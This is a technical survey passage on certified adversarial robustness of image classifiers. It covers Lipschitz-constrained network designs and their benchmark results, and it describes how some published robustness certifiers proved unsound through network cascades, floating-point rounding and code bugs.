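Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, so researchers bound it layer by layer. A linear layer stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. A ReLU never stretches them, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the linear layers' spectral norms.

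In an ordinary network, the product of the layer norms is very large. Ten layers of norm 2 give L ≤ 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of 10/(1,024 × √2), or about 0.007. Leino and colleagues computed a bound of more than ten million for a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training.

Part of the problem is that the product of the layers' norms can be far higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the ten layers act on two values. The odd layers double the first value and halve the second, and the even layers do the reverse. Every layer has norm 2, so the product is 1,024. But each pair of layers cancels out, so the network returns its input and its true constant is 1. With the true constant, the same margin would certify a radius of 7.1.

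A tighter bound would not solve the whole problem, because the outputs of ordinary networks do change sharply over small distances. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2 at a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier certifies a radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

The approach therefore requires building layers with known Lipschitz constants whose product tightly bounds the constant of the whole network, and training the network to have large margins despite the limit on its Lipschitz constant.

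### Smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

Randomized smoothing can be seen as another way to enforce a Lipschitz constant. Let p be the probability that a smoothed classifier assigns to a certain class. When the image moves, p changes at a rate of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density, Φ is the corresponding cumulative distribution function, and σ is the standard deviation of the smoothing noise. Since Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p, the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, whatever the base network.

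The difference between two transformed scores can change twice as fast, at a rate of 2/σ. Dividing their gap by this rate gives

R = ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ) / (2/σ)

which is the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

Smoothing enforces the bound by averaging over noise, so the base network can have any weights and layers. The networks in the rest of this section get the bound from constraints on their weights instead. They need no sampling, but the constraints limit which functions they can compute.

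### Orthogonal layers

A square matrix W is orthogonal if it preserves the length of every vector. Its norm is therefore 1, and a stack of orthogonal layers has both a norm product and a true Lipschitz constant of 1. The norm product is then an exact bound, whereas it was loose in the ten-layer example.

Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal, because almost any change to its entries breaks the property. A common solution is to train a free matrix V and compute W from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

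W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where V has fewer columns than rows. The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. W therefore reverses the part of the vector inside that space and leaves the rest alone, like a mirror. In algebra, P is symmetric and P² = P, so WᵀW = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

For example, if V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and

W = [ 0.6, −0.8 ; −0.8, −0.6 ]

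where the semicolon separates the rows. This turns the vector (3, 4) into (−1.4, −4.8), and both have length 5.

Lai and colleagues apply the formula to convolutions after a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. If all these matrices are orthogonal, so is the convolution. One such layer cannot represent every orthogonal map. For example, a reflection is never a quarter turn. But two reflections in a row make a rotation, so stacked layers can represent some of the maps that a single layer cannot.

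Other formulas use a matrix exponential (SOC), a matrix inverse (Cayley) or a matrix square root (LOT), and some need a lot of memory. When Lai and colleagues put different layers into the same design, they had to cut the main part of the network from 12 layers to 6 for Cayley and to 2 for LOT. SOC and LOT also use approximations with a limited number of steps, so their layers may not be exactly 1-Lipschitz.

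### What the constraint rules out

A 1-Lipschitz network built from ReLUs and ordinary linear layers cannot represent some simple 1-Lipschitz functions. The usual way to compute an absolute value is

|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z)

The first layer, which maps z to (z, −z), and the layer that adds the two outputs each have norm √2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 reduces the output from |z| to |z|/2, which halves every margin that depends on it.

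Researchers therefore often replace ReLU with MinMax, which sorts its inputs in pairs. A MinMax network can compute |z| with layers that all have norm 1. The first layer outputs z/√2 and −z/√2, MinMax sorts these into |z|/√2 and −|z|/√2, and a final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns |z|. Leino and colleagues found that MinMax improved their networks substantially. According to Brau and colleagues, ReLU networks with residual connections can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but nobody has shown this for functions with several outputs, which classifiers need.

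Preserving length also restricts convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps the image around at its borders preserves length only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can shift the image but cannot blur it or detect edges. Convolutions that mix channels are less restricted.

Attention layers, the core of the transformer networks behind modern language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention computes a weighted average of its inputs, and the weights depend on products of those inputs. Suppose the inputs are three numbers, δ, t and −t, with weights proportional to the exponentials of δ·δ, δ·t and −δ·t. For small δ, the average is about δ(1 + 2t²)/3, so a small change in δ is multiplied by about 67 when t = 10 and about 6,700 when t = 100. On a bounded set of inputs the factor is finite, but it can still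 be far too large for a useful certificate.

Some designs replace the dot products in attention with squared distances or rescale the weights. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, so this line of work has not benefited from the architecture that has scaled best elsewhere.

### Training with a "not certified" class

GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, doesn't fix the Lipschitz constant in advance. It adds one more class to the classifier, which means "not certified". For a predicted class j, the extra class gets the score

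max over i ≠ j of ( fᵢ(x) + ε · Kᵢⱼ )

where Kᵢⱼ bounds how fast the lead of j over i can change. This is the highest score that a rival could reach relative to j within radius ε. If it stays below the score of j, no perturbation in the ball can change the label.

In a 1-Lipschitz network, Kᵢⱼ is at most √2. Suppose it equals √2 and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.5. At ε = 0.2, the extra class scores 1.5 + 0.2√2 ≈ 1.78, which is below 2.0, so the network returns its label with a certificate. At ε = 0.4, the extra class has the highest score, about 2.07, so the network does not certify the label.

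Training uses the ordinary loss over all the classes, including the extra one, which is never the correct label. The loss falls when the true class's lead grows or when K shrinks, so gradient descent encourages both. On CIFAR-10, training reduced the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant to 15.8. Leino and colleagues also searched for pairs of images whose outputs differ greatly relative to the distance between the images, and found that the true constant is at least 11.0.

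Leino and colleagues proved that if local constants, computed around each image, can certify a finite set of images, then some other classifier can certify the same images with a single constant for the whole input space. Many researchers had thought that a global constant was too crude and that certificates needed local ones. The proof shows only that such a classifier exists, and ordinary training might not find it.

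At ℓ2 radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10, GloRo's network had a clean accuracy of 77.0%, an accuracy under PGD of 69.2% and a CRA of 58.4%. The best earlier deterministic method, which used local constants, had a CRA of 51.3%. Of the 41.6 points between GloRo's CRA and 100%, 23.0 were errors on clean images, 7.8 were images misclassified only under PGD, and 10.8 were images that withstood PGD but were not certified. Replacing the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, a product of layer norms, with the lower estimate would have raised CRA to about 64%, so the looseness of the bound lowered CRA by at most about 6 points.

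GloRo certified the entire CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing. Smoothing still had a higher CRA, at 64.2%. GloRo's certificates depend on a correct calculation of the Lipschitz constant, and the next section describes errors in its reference code.

### Margins as a limited resource

A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant cannot make every margin large. The constant limits how fast scores can change with distance between images, so a large margin at one image can limit the margin at a nearby image of another class. Lai and colleagues make a related argument with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. A small Lipschitz constant keeps this complexity low, which limits how far training can reduce a loss that requires large margins on all the training images.

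An earlier loss rewarded larger margins without taking this limit into account, including on images that were already safe. Lai and colleagues replaced it with logit annealing:

L = −T · (1 − p)^β · log p

Here p is the probability of the true class, computed after subtracting an offset from its score and dividing all the scores by a temperature T. The offset keeps the loss high unless the true class's score is well above the others. The factor (1 − p)^β reduces the loss on images where this margin is already large. With β = 2, the factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.01 at p = 0.9, so training concentrates on the images with smaller margins.

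On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the median certified radius was 0.258 with the ordinary loss, 0.275 with the earlier reward for margins and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii were also less spread out with logit annealing than with the earlier reward.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table lists networks trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. Lai and colleagues developed BRONet and trained it with logit annealing. Hu and colleagues developed LipNeXt. Figures are percentages, except parameter counts, which are in millions.

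| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 72/255 | CRA, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | – | 77.0 | 58.4 | – | – |
| Cayley (2021) | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| LOT (2022) | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
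| BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small (2026) | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large (2026) | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

At the smallest radius, CRA rose by almost 15 points in five years, and clean accuracy rose by 8. ReLU networks improved much more slowly at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 over a similar period. Progress at the largest radius has been weaker. AOL still leads there, although it has the lowest clean accuracy in the table. Its loss function favours large margins over accuracy.

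The larger of the two LipNeXt networks has four times as many parameters as the smaller. Its CRA is higher at 36/255 but lower at 72/255 and 108/255. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further, clean accuracy kept rising but CRA fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on its training images does not carry over to new ones.

Adding training images generated by a diffusion model reduces this problem. The next table shows networks trained this way. Lai and colleagues used four million generated images.

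| Network with generated data | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 72/255 | CRA, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| BRONet | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The extra images raised BRONet's CRA by 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12.0 points at 108/255. The choice of layer mattered much less. When Lai and colleagues tested seven types of layer in one design with the same loss and generated data, CRA at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. LOT scored lowest, with only two layers in the main part of the network because of its memory use. With enough data, the largest LipNeXt network also improved at all three radii.

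### Scaling to billions of parameters

Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues report that they often could not fit even the CIFAR-100 training images well. Larger networks might have helped, but training them took a lot of computation because every step required computing orthogonal matrices from free parameters.

LipNeXt avoids this computation by updating the orthogonal matrix directly. Each training step multiplies the current matrix X by a small rotation:

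X_new = X · exp(A)

where A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, because exp(A)ᵀ · exp(A) = exp(−A) · exp(A) = I. When the step is small, three terms are accurate enough:

exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2

Under this approximation, a step that rotates by 0.01 radians in two dimensions changes lengths by about one part in a billion. Larger steps use more terms. Errors still accumulate over many steps, so Hu and colleagues replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data.

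LipNeXt also has no convolutions. In each block it shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, in four different directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Within the blocks, only the shifts move information across the image. Without them, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%.

These changes made training much faster for a given size. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through the data on eight graphics processors, while BRONet with 86 million parameters took 10.5 minutes. The table shows ImageNet results for training without generated data.

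| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 72/255 | CRA, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 98 million | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

BRONet's advantage over LiResNet at 36/255 comes more from its loss than from its orthogonal layers. Adding the logit annealing loss to LiResNet raised CRA by 1.3 points, changing how the network reduces image resolution added 0.5, and the orthogonal layers added another 0.5.

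BRONet, trained with two million generated images, reached a clean accuracy of 52.3% and a CRA of 40.7%, 30.3% and 21.6% at the three radii. At 36/255, its CRA is only half a point below that of the largest LipNeXt network, which has more than 20 times as many parameters but was trained without generated data. Hu and colleagues did not report an ImageNet network that combined the larger size with generated data.

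At radius 1, the largest LipNeXt network has a certified robust accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for a LiResNet with 51 million parameters. Because the networks differ in size, it is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from LipNeXt's design.

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of network size using 400 of the ImageNet classes, also at radius 1. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide, which multiplied its parameters by about 16, raised CRA from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Adding layers at a fixed width helped less, raising CRA from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32 and only 26.8% with 128. Hu and colleagues describe the gains from scale as non-saturating, which fits their results for width better than those for depth.

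On the full dataset, enlarging the network from one to two billion parameters raised CRA by 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and by 1.3 points at radius 1. When trained for the smaller radius, the two-billion-parameter network still misclassifies 43% of unperturbed images. These errors account for most of the 58.8 points by which its CRA falls short of 100%.

### Networks built for the ℓ∞ norm

The same idea works under the ℓ∞ norm with a slightly different certificate. If no score can change by more than the largest pixel change, the margin can shrink by at most twice that amount, so the certified radius is margin/2. Certifying a radius of 8/255 requires a margin above 16/255, or about 0.063.

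Ordinary layers become very weak under this constraint because the absolute weights of each unit can add up to at most 1. Suppose a classifier has to tell an all-black image of d pixels from images with a single white pixel. A linear unit that treats all pixels alike can give each a weight of at most 1/d, so one white pixel raises its output by only 1/d. Raising every pixel of the black image by 1/(2d) moves the output halfway to that value, so the certified radius can be at most 1/(2d). The output of a unit that returned the largest pixel value would change by 1, which would allow a certified radius of 1/2.

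Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved that adding layers does not remove this limit. For "or", "and" and many other simple rules on d black-or-white pixels, there is a set of images on which no network of this standard kind can certify a radius above 1/(2d). With only 16 pixels, this bound is slightly less than 8/255.

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaced the weighted sum with a distance. Each unit computes

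u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

which is the largest difference between an input value and the corresponding stored value, plus a constant. By the triangle inequality, moving x by ε changes this distance by at most ε, so every layer is 1-Lipschitz without any constraint on w.

Such a network can in principle store every training image and classify by the nearest one, but it is hard to train. Only the input that differs most from its weight affects a unit's output, so most gradients are zero. The original method therefore trained with a smoother distance, the ℓp norm, and raised p from about 8 to 1,000. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, showed that this smoothing loosens the Lipschitz bound of a layer with d inputs to d^(1/p). For six layers with about 5,000 units each, the combined bound is around 600 at p = 8 and falls to 1.05 at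 p = 1,000.

A fixed margin target means little early in training. In a network trained with the original method, only 1.62% of the CIFAR-10 training images reached the target margin, and the figure stayed below 2.5% even after much longer training. The improved method starts with the usual cross-entropy loss, which enlarges margins regardless of the Lipschitz constant, and gradually switches to a loss that rewards margins only up to a limit. This change raised certified robust accuracy at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06% with the same architecture.

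SortNet, from the 2022 paper, generalizes the distance unit. It sorts the differences from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum, where each weight is the previous one multiplied by a constant less than 1. If the constant is 0, only the largest difference counts and the unit computes an ℓ∞ distance. Training uses a random estimate of the sum, which avoids sorting.

SortNet's CRA of 40.39% at 8/255 is about 4.5 points higher than the best ReLU network's. Their clean accuracy is similar, so the gain comes mainly from certifying more of the images that SortNet classifies correctly. SortNet still misclassifies 45% of clean images, and these can't count toward its CRA.

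## Certificates that turned out to be false, from 2022

CRA is a lower bound on true robust accuracy only if the certifier is sound, meaning that it certifies only robust inputs. Several published certifiers have been unsound. In one case, the proofs covered each network in an ensemble but not the rule that combined the networks. In others, the mathematics was correct, but rounding errors or bugs in the code made the certifier unsound.

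### Chaining networks in a cascade

Because single networks had low CRA in 2018, Wong and colleagues also tried chaining several. They trained each later network only on images the earlier ones could not certify. To classify an image, the cascade runs the networks in order and returns the label and certificate of the first one that certifies its own prediction. If none does, it returns the last network's label without a certificate. Their headline CRA of 63.6% on CIFAR-10 came from such a cascade.

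Mangal and colleagues proved that a cascade can issue false certificates even if every network in it has a sound certifier. For example, suppose each image is a single pixel and the radius is 0.1. Network A returns "dog" for pixel values above 0.4, network B returns "dog" for values above 0.8, and both return "cat" for lower values. Each network certifies an image if the image is more than 0.1 from that network's decision boundary.

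1. At 0.48, network A returns "dog" but cannot certify it, because its boundary is only 0.08 away. Network B returns "cat" and certifies it. The cascade therefore returns "cat" with a certificate.
2. At 0.52, network A's boundary is 0.12 away, so it certifies "dog". The cascade returns "dog" with a certificate and never runs network B.

The two images differ by only 0.04, but the cascade certifies a different label for each. Network A labels both images "dog" and network B labels both "cat", so each network's own guarantee holds. The cascade's label changes because it uses a different network for each image, and no certificate covers that switch.

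*Cascading Robustness Verification* runs several verifiers in turn on one network, which avoids this problem because the label always comes from that network.

### An attack on the original cascades

Mangal and colleagues built an attack from their proof and ran it on the cascades of two to seven networks released by Wong and colleagues. For an image that the cascade labels y, the attack picks a network that gives the image a different label. It then searches the ball around the image for a point where that network certifies its label and no earlier network certifies any label. The last network needs no certificate, because the cascade returns its label by default.

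Running the certifiers at every step would take too much computation, so the attack approximates them. It raises the chosen network's score for its label and pushes each earlier network's scores for different labels closer together, which makes its predictions less likely to be certified.

In the table, "false certificates" is the share of images counted in the claimed CRA for which the attack found an adversarial example. All figures are percentages.

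| Test set, norm and radius | Network type | CRA, best single network | CRA claimed for cascade | False certificates | Cascade accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | Small | 95.54 | 96.33 | 88.71 | 11.17 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Small | 56.21 | 65.41 | 88.87 | 7.67 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | Large | 52.65 | 64.87 | 10.47 | 58.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Small | 20.58 | 28.32 | 16.00 | 23.79 |
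| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Large | 43.96 | 74.50 | 51.95 | 35.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | Residual | 51.65 | 58.65 | 3.41 | 56.68 |

The paper's abstract reports the first row as 11% accuracy under attack against a claimed 97%. The cascade in that row is far less robust than its best single network, which has a proven CRA of 95.54%.

Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the CRA of its best network. In their results, this holds for seven of the eight MNIST cascades but none of the seven CIFAR-10 cascades. The CIFAR-10 cascades may be more robust than their single networks, but their certificates cannot be used to prove it. The accuracies under attack are only upper limits on robust accuracy. For the small MNIST cascade at radius 0.3, accuracy fell from 7.67% to 4.93% when the attack used the real certifiers.

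### Voting instead of cascading

Mangal and colleagues also describe a sound way to combine networks. Each network has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the ensemble returns the label with the largest total weight. It certifies this label only if, for every rival label,

weight certified for the winner > weight without a certificate + weight certified for the rival

A network with a sound certificate keeps its label throughout the ball. In the worst case, all the networks without one switch to the same rival label. The left-hand side of the inequality is then the smallest vote the winning label can keep, and the right-hand side is the largest vote the rival can receive. If the inequality holds, the winning label stays ahead throughout the ball.

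In the one-pixel example, two equally weighted networks would not certify "cat" at 0.48, because only network B's weight is certified, and that is exactly half the total rather than more than half.

Voting can raise CRA, depending on how the networks' certificates overlap. Suppose three equally weighted networks each have a CRA of 50% on 100 images. An image counts toward the ensemble's CRA only if at least two networks correctly certify it. The networks issue 150 correct certificates in total, so at most 75 images can count. The ensemble reaches this limit if each of 75 images has exactly two correct certificates. If all three networks correctly certify the same 50 images, the ensemble's CRA is also 50%.

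The trained networks fell far short of this ideal. Those from the original cascades overlapped too little in the images they certified, because each later network trained on the images that the earlier ones had failed to certify. Combined with equal weights, the small CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 had a CRA of 18.58%, compared with 46.43% for the best single network. When Mangal and colleagues learned the weights from data, nearly all the weight usually went to one network.

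Mangal and colleagues also trained three networks independently on all the training images, but these networks were too similar. When the three voted with equal weight, their certified robust accuracy (CRA) was 43.48% at the same radius. Voting did not raise CRA above that of the best single network in any of the experiments. Mangal and colleagues suggest training networks to balance overlap and diversity, but leave this to future work.

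### Rounding in the certificate

Proofs of robustness usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers store a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every operation. If the exact certified radius of a linear classifier is 2/3 and the computer rounds to four decimal places, it reports 0.6667, which is slightly too large. A perturbation of length 0.66668 can then change the label even though it is inside the reported radius.

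*Getting a-Round Guarantees* presents a systematic search for false certificates. The attack moves straight towards the decision boundary by the certified distance, then tries thousands of nearby points whose pixel values differ by only one or two of the smallest steps the computer can represent. In one example, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, a linear classifier had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925 at an image of a digit, but a perturbation with a computed length of 333.6087764918924 changed the label.

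Rounding also affects the computed length of a perturbation, so the paper uses a weak test, which accepts the computed length, and a strong test, which requires an upper bound on the true length to be within the certified radius. On random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded in about 50% of cases under the weak test, because rounding makes the radius too large about half the time, and in 5% under the strong test. On classifiers trained to separate pairs of MNIST digits, the highest success rates were 23.24% under the weak test and 0.16% under the strong test.

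For neural networks, the paper used only the weak test. It found an adversarial example for each image, then checked whether a verifier would certify a radius equal to the example's distance from the image. A sound verifier would never certify that radius. A mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 cases (15.8%) for an ordinary MNIST network. β-CROWN, part of the α,β-CROWN verifier, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 cases for a very small network.

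The experiment placed each radius where rounding could determine the result, so these rates, including the 15.8%, do not show how many of the certificates behind a published CRA are false. At a fixed radius such as 2/255, an error in the 13th decimal place matters only for images whose true distance to the boundary is almost exactly 2/255.

The attack also reached a success rate of 21.11% on randomized smoothing, using votes with 100 noisy copies and very strong noise. With 10,000 copies, the rate fell to 4.79%, which suggests that chance variation in close votes contributed and that rounding may not be the only cause.

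Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, construct a larger violation, in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example exists at distance 0.8. They also propose a sound version of smoothing that runs at essentially the same speed on images with whole-number pixel values. On the image classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the usual ones.

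### Rounded interval arithmetic

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't reliably prevent false certificates, because the rounding error depends on the number of operations and the size of the numbers. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, the error ranges from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³. The largest errors come from a linear model built with extreme values, for which even a margin of 0.1 was not enough.

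The paper's remedy is rounded interval arithmetic. The computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. After every operation, it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact result must lie between them. In the four-decimal example, the interval for 2/3 is 0.6666 to 0.6667, and the certifier reports 0.6666. With this change, the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers dropped to zero under both tests.

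### Estimating a Lipschitz constant from below

Programs that compute Lipschitz certificates often use power iteration to estimate the norm of each weight matrix M, which is the most that M can stretch a vector. This method starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and returns the stretch ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that M stretches most. Since M cannot stretch any vector by more than its norm, the estimate approaches the norm from below. An estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large.

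*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) instead uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Each step replaces the current matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the norm. After n steps, the method takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the norm of the current matrix, and then takes the 2ⁿ-th root to undo the squaring.

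The table compares the methods on a matrix that doubles the first of two values and leaves the second unchanged. The matrix's true norm is 2, and power iteration starts from the vector (1, 1).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both methods converge quickly here, but only Gram iteration is safe to stop at any step. Power iteration can also get stuck at the wrong value, as it does at 1 when it starts from (0, 1). Small errors compound across layers. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 1% too low, the product is almost 10% too low and every radius is about 11% too large.

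### Errors in GloRo's reference code

Tobler and colleagues found further problems in the code that Leino and colleagues released with GloRo, their method for training Lipschitz-bounded networks. During power iteration, the code divides each vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, which avoids dividing by zero. For a layer with very small weights, the vector can be much shorter than 10⁻⁹, so the division leaves it too short and the estimated norm is too low.

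To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's predictions and true robustness stayed essentially the same. But the code now computed a tiny Lipschitz constant and reported a CRA of 98.42% at ℓ2 radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, so true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

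Another error was that the code certified an output at any radius if all its scores were equal, even though the smallest change to the input could then alter the label. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces equal scores. A third error came from rounding, which made the code compute a Lipschitz constant of zero when weights were near 10⁻³⁸.

The attacks required altered weights or specially chosen inputs. On networks trained normally with GloRo, a sound certifier gave almost the same CRA as the original code, so these errors do not show that the CRA published for GloRo was badly wrong.

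### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote that sound certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks mathematical proofs about the code. Assuming a few standard facts about matrices, the tool confirmed that whenever the program certifies an output, the network is robust there. The program uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot make its certificates too large. It shortens the numbers during Gram iteration to keep them manageable, and adds a bound on the resulting error.

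The table shows results for networks trained with GloRo. Accuracies are percentages.

| Test set and ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | CRA, GloRo code | CRA, verified certifier | Time to compute Lipschitz bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.41 | 95.40 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1 | 79.57 | 79.54 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7 | 36.17 | 35.95 | 19 hours |

The program computes the Lipschitz bounds once per network. After that, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network.

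Verification lowered CRA by at most 0.22 points. The restrictions on the network lowered it much more, because the certifier works only on fully connected ReLU layers without bias terms, and such networks perform poorly on CIFAR-10. At the same radius (36/255), LiResNet reaches 78.1% with generated training images and an unverified certifier.

### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, but in use the network rounds its calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed that this rounding can invalidate the verified certificates, but for normally trained networks it found violations only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii in the table, an attack limited to valid 8-bit images found no false certificates.

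Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. With exact arithmetic, the scores barely change. But near one million, the network's 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a signal of 0.01 added to one million is rounded away.

The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found adversarial images within the radius for 24 of those images. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates issued.

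Murray's remedy is a stricter check. For each rival class, it requires

margin − K · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where K limits how fast the exact margin can change, E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image itself, and E₂ bounds it everywhere in the ball. The check rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false. It lowered CRA only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where measurements of the network at higher precision recovered most of the loss.

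Verifiers that analyse a network layer by layer have the same weakness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) had already found false certificates from two of them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the computer's operations, so a certificate that holds on one computer may fail on another. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

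### Checking a published figure

A published CRA should come with its radius, norm and pixel scale. Many programs divide pixel values by a constant such as 0.225 before passing an image to the network, so a radius of 2/255 on the divided scale is 0.45/255 on the original one. Mangal and colleagues converted the radius for this reason when they attacked the CIFAR-10 cascades.

A soundness argument should cover the whole system that returns the label, including any rule for combining networks. For a Lipschitz certificate, the final bounds should come from a method that cannot underestimate the Lipschitz constant, even if training used power iteration. Weights from an untrusted source need extra care, because the worst rounding and coding failures came from deliberately altered weights.

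Researchers should report accuracy under attack alongside certified robust accuracy (CRA), using the same images and radius, and the attack should target the whole system. A CRA higher than the accuracy under attack shows that the certifier is unsound, but a lower CRA is only weak evidence that it is sound, because a few false certificates hardly change either total. Attacking each certified image individually is a better test, since a single successful attack within the certified radius proves the certifier unsound.

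The number of test images affects both this check and the precision of CRA. In Murray's altered MNIST network, the attack found about one certificate in 400 to be false. A random sample of 100 certified images would include none of these about 78% of the time, and a sample of 500 would include none about 28% of the time.

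## Whether the data limit certified robust accuracy

Since CRA cannot exceed true robust accuracy, any limit the data place on robustness also limits CRA, whatever the training method or verifier. The dimension barriers for randomized smoothing, by contrast, apply only to certificates based on vote shares.

The data could limit certified robust accuracy in two ways. The classes might lie so close together that no accurate classifier is robust. Or a robust and accurate classifier might exist, but the training set might be too small for any method to find it.

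### Robust learning can need more samples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many training examples robustness requires. In their main model, each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = y·θ + σz

where θ is an unknown vector of length √d, z is standard normal noise, and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). Under these assumptions, one labelled example is enough to train an accurate classifier, a linear one with weights w = yx.

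Robustness takes more examples. For an ℓ∞ radius ε up to a small constant, the number n needed is roughly in the range

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm and every type of classifier.

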